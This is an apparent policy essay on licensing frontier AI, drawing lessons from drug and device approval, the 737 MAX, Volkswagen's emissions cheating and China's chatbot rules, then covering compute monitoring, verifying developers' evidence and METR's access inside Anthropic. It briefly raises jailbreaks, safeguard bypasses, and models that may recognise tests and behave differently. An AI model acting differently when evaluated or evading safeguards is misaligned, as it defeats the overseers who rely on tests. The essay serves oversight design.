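Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", unless the provider described the change in advance at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be.

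### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA has worked out this idea in more detail for medical devices that use AI. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The permission is fairly narrow, because the agency recommends a "limited number" of specific modifications (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025) and some changes still require a new submission.

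Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a serious lung disease without surgery, has been through the process. Its makers had to show that an updated version met the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. They tested the update on patients whose data they had not used in training, and compared its results for subgroups with the previous version's. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the procedure.

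Only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one of these plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The manufacturers of some of the other devices may not have intended to change them.

A licence for the imaginary Larkspur 3 could include a plan like this:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
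| Tighten a filter | Make the change at once and report it within a day |
| Loosen a filter | Show that it still blocks a secret set of harmful requests as often as the approved version did |
| Add a tool or raise the token limit | Repeat the hacking and biology tests and stay below the approved limits |
| Train the model further | Apply again if any dangerous capability passes its approved limit |
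| Publish the weights | Apply again |

Safety fixes would go through immediately under this plan, and the examiners could concentrate on changes that add danger. The comparison with the approved version matters because small declines add up. If each update only had to be nearly as good as the last, and each let through 5% more harmful requests, the model would let through about 2.7 times as many after 20 updates as it did at the start. The Fibresolve plan avoids this by holding every update to the original targets.

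The scheme would still suit frontier models less well than software that reads lung scans. Freyer and colleagues object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI, even in medicine. Fibresolve has one job, and its makers can count how often it gets the diagnosis right. Larkspur 3 would have thousands of uses, and training meant to improve its coding might also make it better at something nobody had thought to test, which a developer could miss even after repeating every test in the plan.

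A change plan also isn't triggered when the danger comes from outside. If somebody finds a new jailbreak, or builds software that makes the model much better at hacking, the developer hasn't modified anything. The authority would need to hear about such discoveries and be able to reopen its decision. Medical regulators have a similar gap. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, which doesn't count as a reportable event.

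The channels for reporting AI flaws are weaker still. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic set up an open jailbreak disclosure programme for Fable 5 after the suspension, but it pays nothing and covers only cyber security. A licensing authority shouldn't have to rely on a chief executive's personal contact with the Treasury Secretary to learn about flaws.

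### Why nobody can recall published weights

All these arrangements assume that someone can still change or withdraw the model. Anthropic could do both because Fable 5 ran only on its servers and those of its cloud partners. The company cut off hundreds of millions of people on the day the order came, and later applied the new classifier to every user at once.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. People can copy the file, and nobody has a list of who has done so. Classifiers and account monitoring are separate from the model, so anyone with the weights can run it without them. Refusals are partly in the weights, but users can remove them with further training. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the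 old one.

On the day of the Fable order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a coding version of Kimi K2.7 with open weights. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as the American model Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. The US government had cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, including Americans', but could not do the same with Kimi K2.7. This hardly matters if the ability was as minor as Anthropic maintains, but it would matter a great deal if a model could help to make a pathogen.

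Permanence also has advantages for users. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can't suddenly lose it because two organisations in Washington and San Francisco disagree about a jailbreak. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, released an open-weight model within a day of the order and presented the suspension as proof that foreign customers can't rely on American models. That argument has some merit, but a criminal who has a copy of an open model can't be cut off either.

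An authority that approves open weights therefore has to judge every later change in advance. It should test the model without its safeguards and after hostile fine-tuning, and allow for cheaper computing and better tools in future. It might also require the developer to first offer the model as a hosted service for several months, so that outsiders could find the worst flaws while they could still be fixed. Several months would have been long enough to expose the Fable 5 bypass, but probably not a danger that depends on tools from 2029. If the authority changed its mind then, it could order the developer and the main download sites to delete their copies, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

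## What have licences delivered elsewhere?

Regulators have licensed drugs, medical devices, aircraft and cars for decades, and China already decides which AI chatbots companies may offer to the public. One refusal spared the United States a disaster, but several approvals went badly wrong. None of these products is much like a frontier model, so why each licence worked or failed matters more than how often licences worked.

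### How the United States refused thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The drug was soon sold in more than 40 countries, where pregnant women took it for morning sickness. American law already required evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey recalls in a memoir published by the FDA that her supervisors chose it for her because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

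Kelsey and the two colleagues who reviewed the chemistry and the animal studies all found gaps. Many of the doctors' reports struck Kelsey as testimonials rather than scientific studies. The agency declared the application incomplete, and did so again after Merrell sent more material. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking the drug for a long time. She asked what it might do to a fetus exposed for months, and Merrell had no adequate study. That November the company told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Thousands of children around the world were eventually born with severely shortened limbs.

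The FDA refused to approve thalidomide before anyone there knew that it deforms babies. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, writes that the news surprised her and that the agency's objections had been largely theoretical. The refusal worked because the company had to show that the drug was safe, so the reviewers only had to point out that the evidence was missing. A government with only the power to block a drug would have had to prove a danger it didn't yet know about. This is probably the best argument from any industry for a true licence.

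American law at the time could have let thalidomide onto the market by default. A new drug was approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, and Kelsey had heard of one case in which the agency missed the deadline. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. Since then, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a new drug has needed an affirmative decision.

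The refusal also didn't keep thalidomide away from American patients. While the application was pending, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 people, at least 207 of them pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. These were nominally clinical trials, but Kelsey says the company told some of the doctors they didn't need to keep careful records. Merrell had given the FDA a list of 30 or 40 investigators, and the agency learned about the rest only after the company had given up on the drug. The FDA later identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide.

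### Approved drugs that needed new warnings

Most drugs get a licence, so the record of approved drugs is better evidence of how licensing ordinarily performs than one refusal is. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety problem serious enough for a formal response. There were 123 such events: 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

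Critics of approval could fairly cite the 32%, and defenders could reply that only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. Both figures are right, but they differ because most of what the FDA learned after approval changed how doctors used a drug rather than whether they used it.

The share also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020 later had some safety action. But that total includes ordinary additions to the warnings on the label. At most 12 of the drugs (23%) had actions that fit the stricter categories Downing and colleagues used.

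Two findings from Downing and colleagues matter for the design of an AI licence. Half of the affected drugs took more than 4.2 years to reach their first safety event, and few AI models stay in use that long. Flaws in a popular model may be found much sooner, as the Fable 5 bypass was, but a harm that takes years to show might not appear until the model is out of use. Drugs approved close to the agency's deadline also had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety events of other drugs. Officials hurrying to meet a deadline may let more problems through, or the hardest applications may take the longest and carry the most risk. The study can't separate these explanations, but either is a reason to worry about a fixed 30-day review for every model.

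Regulators often approve a drug with questions outstanding and ask the company to answer them later. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, studied the 20 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. For the drugs that received expedited review, companies had tested effectiveness in a median of 104 patients taking the drug, compared with 580 for the others. By the rule of three, a side effect that appeared in none of 104 patients could still affect nearly 3% of users. The FDA attached 85 follow-up commitments to the 20 approvals. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another eight for review, which left 51 unfinished.

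That figure has become a standard exhibit against conditional approval, and it is rather old. The FDA gained the power to require such studies, and to fine companies that neglected them, only in 2007. Before then it could only ask for written promises, as Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. Later results look better, though not uniformly:

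- Of 614 studies that the FDA required in 2009 and 2010, companies had completed 54% five to six years later and had not started about 20%, according to MedShadow's *Many Required Postmarketing Studies for New Drugs Never Completed*.
- In the 2024 fiscal year, 70% of open requirements were on schedule, RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports.
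- For drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, companies completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials, or 86%, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*.

The last result isn't directly comparable with the 26 of 85. The 20 drugs of 2008 had more than four commitments each, while the newer study found only 88 trials among 370 drugs, so the researchers must have counted a much narrower class of obligation. Companies probably do follow through more often than they did in 2008. But an AI authority that licensed a model on the promise of later evidence should expect much of it to arrive late, perhaps after the developer has replaced the model.

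A licence also certifies only what its standard requires. From 1938 to 1962, American law required proof that a drug was safe, but generally not that it worked. When outside experts later reviewed the drugs approved in those years, they found only 12% effective for everything their makers claimed. By 1984 the FDA had concluded that about a third did not work at all. The approvals had been correct by the standard of the time, but patients who took "approved" to mean "effective" were wrong, much like a reader who stops after the first sentence of the Larkspur 3 notice.

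### Medical AI approved by resemblance

The FDA also licenses AI medical devices, most of them without trials comparable to a new drug's. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) counts 1,247 authorised AI devices, of which 1,195 (96%) entered the market because the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The total number authorised has since passed 1,500.

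American law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need full approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A Class II device can take a shorter route, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute. Its maker names an earlier device, called a predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. The new device must also have the same technological characteristics or, if it works differently, be at least as safe and raise no different questions about safety. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but only as much as it needs to judge whether the two devices are similar enough, and it must consider the least burdensome way of getting it.

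Full approval requires a manufacturer to show that a device is safe enough, while 510(k) requires it to show that the device is similar enough to an earlier one. The shorter 510(k) route made good sense for catheters and leg braces, because their shape determines how they behave. It also saves examiners from repeating the same trial for every new bandage.

A device cleared by this route can serve as the predicate for the next, though, so later devices can differ greatly from earlier ones. WRDensity, an AI system that assesses breast density in medical images, was cleared in 2020. Kim traces its chain of predicates, many with no AI, back to 1991, where the FDA's records run out. Each step may have looked small to the official who approved it. A device can also have several predicates. The DePuy ASR XL, a hip replacement, had six, and even together they did not cover everything it did.

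Kim argues that similarity is a particularly poor guide to machine learning, since two models with the same design and training data can behave differently. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained the language model BERT, changing only the random starting values of its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Kim also cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical scans, 70 of which did worse on data from outside their training and testing sets. About half of the systems lost five points or less, and a few lost more than 20. The review covered diagnostic systems in general, so it doesn't show how the devices on the FDA's list perform. Only 3% of approved AI devices disclosed a clinical trial, so the public has little evidence of whether the rest are good or bad.

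An AI authority would be strongly tempted to take this route, because examiners short of time would find it much easier to judge that a model behaves no worse than its predecessor than to judge whether it is safe. But the first model in that series of comparisons may never have had a proper examination.

### How Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft

On 8 March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first model of the Boeing 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the 737. The FAA amended the 737's existing certificate, so its review concentrated on what Boeing had changed.

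One of the changes was software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. As first certified, MCAS relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software forced the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

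Boeing had done much of the certification work itself. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The agency relies on them heavily because they know the aircraft and it has too few engineers of its own. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) sets out the five main causes of the disaster listed by the House committee's investigators. Two concerned the design: pressure to keep up with a rival Airbus model, and faulty assumptions, including some about how pilots who had never heard of MCAS would react to it. The other three concerned the licence: Boeing concealed information, its employees had conflicting loyalties when they acted for the FAA, and the company had too much influence over its regulator.

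The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and the result of "regulatory capture", as quoted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, convened by the FAA itself, had already reached a compatible conclusion in 2019. It found that Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS for evaluation as a complete function, so officials saw pieces of the system and nobody outside Boeing put them together.

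The certificate also proved hard to withdraw. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unrepaired MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. An official who has declared a product safe may find it awkward to say otherwise, particularly when the manufacturer promises a fix.

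AI examiners would have even more reason to delegate, because so much of the expertise is in a few companies. The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst version of this problem by requiring an outside assessor, but the developer would still choose and pay the assessor. Delegation can work, since commercial flying became extremely safe under a system that had relied on it for decades. The licence failed when the company's employees did the examining and the agency no longer knew enough to check their work.

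### Cars that recognised the test

In Volkswagen's case, regulators used a valid test and still got a false result. American regulators measure a car's exhaust while it runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars for the model years 2009 to 2015 passed, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified them for sale.

Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected when they were being tested in a laboratory. It tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. A car tested on rollers travels at varying speeds while nobody turns the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.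 The EPA said about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, and Volkswagen later admitted that some 11 million worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions in 2014, when they fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They weren't looking for fraud, and no examiner had found the discrepancy by making the laboratory test stricter. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the technology to meet it evidently existed.

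Volkswagen spent over a year blaming technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. Licensing had not exposed the cheating, but needing another licence for the following year's cars forced the company to admit it. Carpenter and Ezell see the same incentive in drug companies, and it should be even stronger for AI developers, who release a new model every few months.

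A frontier model might recognise that it is being tested even if no engineer programmed it to, so measuring its behaviour in actual use is at least as important as it was for diesels. It would also be harder to arrange. The West Virginia team could get a Volkswagen without asking the company. Outside researchers can also buy access to a public chatbot, but they can't see what it does for other customers or for the developer's own staff. A licence could require the developer to let examiners compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

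### China's approval of chatbots

China has the nearest thing to an AI licence now in force. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers any general chatbot. Although the procedure's official name is usually translated as "filing", the Cyberspace Administration of China can refuse to accept a filing, and a company that launches without one breaks the rules.

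The assessment is mainly about content. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of privacy. The company has to check samples of its training data and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must also show that the service refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The 5% limit is worth including in Western proposals because it stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

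By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, and it has added many more since. An approval system can therefore handle hundreds of AI products without halting the industry, partly because its tests are quick. A company can ask a chatbot a few thousand questions in a day, whereas properly testing whether a model can hack or help someone with a pathogen takes weeks of expert work. A 95% refusal rate would also be far too low for these dangers, since attackers can keep trying.

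The Chinese system licenses services rather than models. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can publish a model's weights for download without this approval, but a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot built on those weights needs it. DeepSeek's models could therefore spread around the world as files whether or not the Cyberspace Administration approved the chatbot. This exemption is reasonable for a government chiefly concerned about what its own citizens read. For a government worried about weapons, it would leave out the publication of weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

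### Why failures among approved products prove so little

A list of approved products that went wrong can't show how much harm the approval system prevented, so these cases don't establish that licences mostly fail.

The record of approved products alone can't show how many dangerous products a licence has stopped. Suppose companies in one country develop 1,000 products, of which 100 are dangerous. The licensing authority stops 80 of the dangerous ones and approves the remaining 920 products, 20 of which later cause harm. In another country, companies develop 920 products, of which 20 are dangerous, and the authority approves them all without checking. Both countries end up with 920 approved products and 20 failures, although the first authority stopped four-fifths of the dangerous products and the second stopped none.

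Counting refusals as well as approvals would help only a little in judging a licence's effect, because the count would include harmless products and omit dangerous ones that companies dropped or fixed before applying. China's regulator lists the services it approves but publishes no comparable count of those it rejects, so outsiders can't judge even the part of its effect that refusals would show.

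The number of recorded failures also rises when a regulator pays attention. All 61 boxed warnings in Downing and colleagues' study exist because somebody noticed a problem and the FDA acted on it. A less attentive agency would have issued fewer warnings, and its record would have looked better.

Studies of approved products can understate how well premarket review predicts safety, because they leave out the products that reviewers rejected. A team led by Maryam Mooghali of Yale examined 193 high-risk devices that had gone through full approval between 2014 and 2023, and found that most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews had no significant association with later recalls. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* quotes their conclusion that premarket evaluation alone has limited power to predict safety. That may well be true, but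 every device in the study had passed. If reviewers had already rejected the devices with the worst warning signs, those signs would predict little among the devices that remained. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most in professional basketball because few short players reach that level.

Comparing places with and without the veto gives better evidence. Thalidomide is close to a natural experiment because the same drug was sold in dozens of countries and refused in one. The United States had 17 recorded cases of birth defects from the drug, all from tablets that reached patients despite the refusal, while nearly all of the world's thousands of cases occurred elsewhere. This is strong evidence that one refusal prevented much suffering. It doesn't show the average value of a refusal, because people remember thalidomide for being the extreme case. The FDA notes that Americans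 argued for two decades after 1962 about whether the new law delayed useful medicines. Patients who died waiting for a good drug are also missing from the record.

Researchers would struggle to repeat the comparison for AI, because a country that refused a model could still suffer a cyberattack launched from abroad with that model. The two countries' losses might therefore look the same even if every refusal had been correct.

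### The conditions that make approval work

These cases are more useful for asking what conditions drug approval depends on and whether frontier AI meets them. Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions in detail. The table lists five, with a judgement of how far AI met each one in December 2026.

| Condition | How drugs meet it | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The law licenses a particular molecule | No. Weights, safeguards and tools all change after release |
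| Known firms | Patents and costly trials reveal who is developing what | Mostly, at the frontier. Much less so for cheaper models |
| Measurable harms | Doctors can define and count liver damage | Only for common faults, not for catastrophes |
| Visible testing | Companies need clearance before they test a drug on people | Partly, and largely because developers cooperate |
| Detectable evasion | Insurers and doctors rarely touch an unapproved drug | Partly, for very large training runs |

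Carpenter and Ezell add that this is easier when an industry has relatively few firms. Drug companies also have whole departments that deal with the regulator and produce much of the information it relies on. The leading AI laboratories have begun to build such teams, but a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has none.

On this evidence, frontier AI fully meets none of the five conditions. That doesn't rule out licensing, because drugs didn't meet all of them in 1960 either. The FDA could see so little of drug testing that Merrell could give thalidomide to 20,000 people without the agency's knowledge. Afterwards the law required companies to report their studies from the start, keep records of harmful effects and, with some exceptions, get patients' consent. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could inspect products and remove them from sale, but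 they couldn't block ordinary drugs beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell estimate that approval took most of a century to evolve.

Legislators can create some of these conditions. They could require developers to register each dangerous-capability test before running it, as drug companies do with trials, so that developers couldn't hide an unwelcome result. They could require developers above a certain size to identify themselves. They could also define the product, as drug law does, by licensing a particular combination of weights, safeguards and tools. But they can't legislate a way to measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. That is an unsolved scientific problem, and an authority set up tomorrow would have to make its decisions without a solution.

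Drug law also improved largely in response to disasters. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide. Carpenter and Ezell would prefer AI regulators to learn from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reports, but they concede that the worst AI harms might be hard to reverse. If the first serious failure of an AI licence were a pandemic, a great many people would die before regulators could improve the rules.

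Evasion through other countries may be easier to overcome than it looks. European countries long regulated drugs more loosely than the United States, with weaker trials and easier standards, but they moved towards the American system, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. Something similar could happen with AI if a large market set a demanding standard early. But while Europe was catching up, American customs officers and pharmacists could keep unapproved European drugs off the shelves, whereas they can't stop people from downloading an unapproved AI model.

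## What enforcement would give a licence force?

Customs officers and pharmacists help keep unapproved drugs off the shelves, but an AI licensing authority would have few such helpers. It would have to find out who is training powerful models, verify what those developers tell it, make evasion unprofitable, and stop anyone from using a model it had refused to license. Its decisions would also have to hold up in court.

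### Finding the training runs

Training a frontier model takes a building full of specialised chips, so data centres are the obvious thing to monitor. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second and any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Chips never reach their full capacity in training. If a cluster at the threshold ran at 40% of capacity, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second, it would need 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The order therefore covered roughly the smallest cluster that could train a reportable model in a month.

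A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of the time, and that many are hard to hide. But if better methods cut the computing a model needs by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with about 2,800 of these chips running for a month. A cloud company might rent that many to an ordinary business customer without much scrutiny.

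Reports from data centres have other gaps. A developer could split a run between several cloud companies, so that none of them sees enough to report. The largest developers increasingly control their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves. Reinforcement learning is also hard to spot from outside, because the model spends most of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Fine-tuning a published model takes too little computing for any plausible reporting rule to catch.

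Chip tracking addresses a different problem, smuggling. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The check can show that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is still near Malaysia, but not what the chip is computing.

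*Certified Safe* lists better tracking and detection of computing among its three urgent recommendations. That still seems right, though the method looks weaker than it did in 2024. Monitoring will mostly find the frontier companies, which are already known. It may be more useful for checking what they declare. If a company reports a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations and its data-centre records suggest three times as much, an inspector can at least ask about the discrepancy.

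### Checking the developer's evidence

Once the authority knows about a model, it depends on the developer for most of its information. Volkswagen and Boeing misled regulators who relied on them in this way, and an AI developer could do so without making up any numbers. It could run the hacking tests with a small token budget, or leave out the version that did worst. The scheme in *Certified Safe* therefore calls for verifying the developer's experiments before checking the results against the requirements.

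To verify the developer's test results, examiners would need to run some of the tests themselves, on the same weights. They would also need a version without safeguards, like the one AISI used when it tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, and the records of every test, including any that the developer abandoned. Finally, they would have to confirm that the model on sale is the one they examined. They could use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an inspector could compare the hash from the examination with one taken later on the company's servers. The filters would need hashes too, and the developer would have to log a new one for every legitimate update.

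American examiners get access to models through agreements with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the agreements allow tests before and after release. A company can still decline to submit a particular model, as Anthropic did when it chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

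September's White House accord adds outside auditors but does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing.

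Some deceptions would still go undetected. An examiner can't ask for the records of a test the company denies running, so the authority would also need employees who are willing to talk. In a draft report of March 2025, a group of experts convened by California recommended whistleblower protection and third-party evaluations. Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* says the group drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies that had undermined evidence about their products' risks. SB 53 then protected some employees. *Certified Safe* puts stronger federal protection among its less urgent recommendations, to be in place by the time approval begins. That protection could reasonably come first, because it costs little and would be useful even if Congress never passed a licensing law.

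Protection from dismissal may not be enough for a researcher whose savings are mostly shares in the company. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of what it collects, and an AI authority could do the same.

### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available test of how much outsiders can learn with good access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the material, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency, computing budgets, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. METR considered the two employees it worked with most closely to be the company's best-informed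 people on the subject.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, with high uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The public can't check much of this because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report of about 100 pages. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Readers are left with published estimates, which Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*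 vary from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

The access did produce one result that is important for licensing. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

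This falls well short of a lie, and a careful company might well shorten its caveats for publication. But suppose a law imposed new duties on any developer whose research had doubled in speed. An authority that read only the public report would conclude that the duties didn't apply, while one with METR's access would at least open an inquiry. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

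Anthropic withheld a few items from METR as too sensitive, and some topics were excluded from the interviews. According to Lorica, METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. Even so, METR's understanding of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was still unsure of its conclusion after 11 weeks. An authority with a 30-day deadline would have had to decide while its experts were still revising their views.

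Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In a pilot earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report points out. The difference is probably due to the subject. The later assessment was about how to make research go faster, while the pilot was about whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, and findings on that can embarrass a company but are of limited use to a competitor.

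Evaluators can also improve a developer's reasoning without having the power to punish the developer. METR (2026) found in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review covering the changes it expected the company to make. A licensing authority could require such changes before allowing a release.

### From guests to inspectors

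In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less favourable terms, and those in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

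Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is only partly fair, because Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or dismiss them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts access and free use of the models. METR still has some reason to be tactful, because it needs to be invited back.

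The more important difference is that an official inspector could refuse a licence because of evidence the public never sees, and a judge could review that evidence in private. METR can influence Anthropic mainly by publishing, so redactions weaken its influence. Legislators could examine the evidence without waiting for a licensing law. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members to read METR's full report.

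Inspectors would also need specific claims to check and agreed methods for checking them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for the language of auditing. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies make few standard claims about risk that an outsider could show to be true or false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Full access to the laboratory would not solve this problem, although it's hard to see how anyone would develop the methods without it.

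### How many examiners it would take

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. The shortage looks hopeless next to Carpenter and Ezell's figure of more than 60,000 American bank examiners. The public bodies also started with small budgets. Britain gave AISI's predecessor £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.

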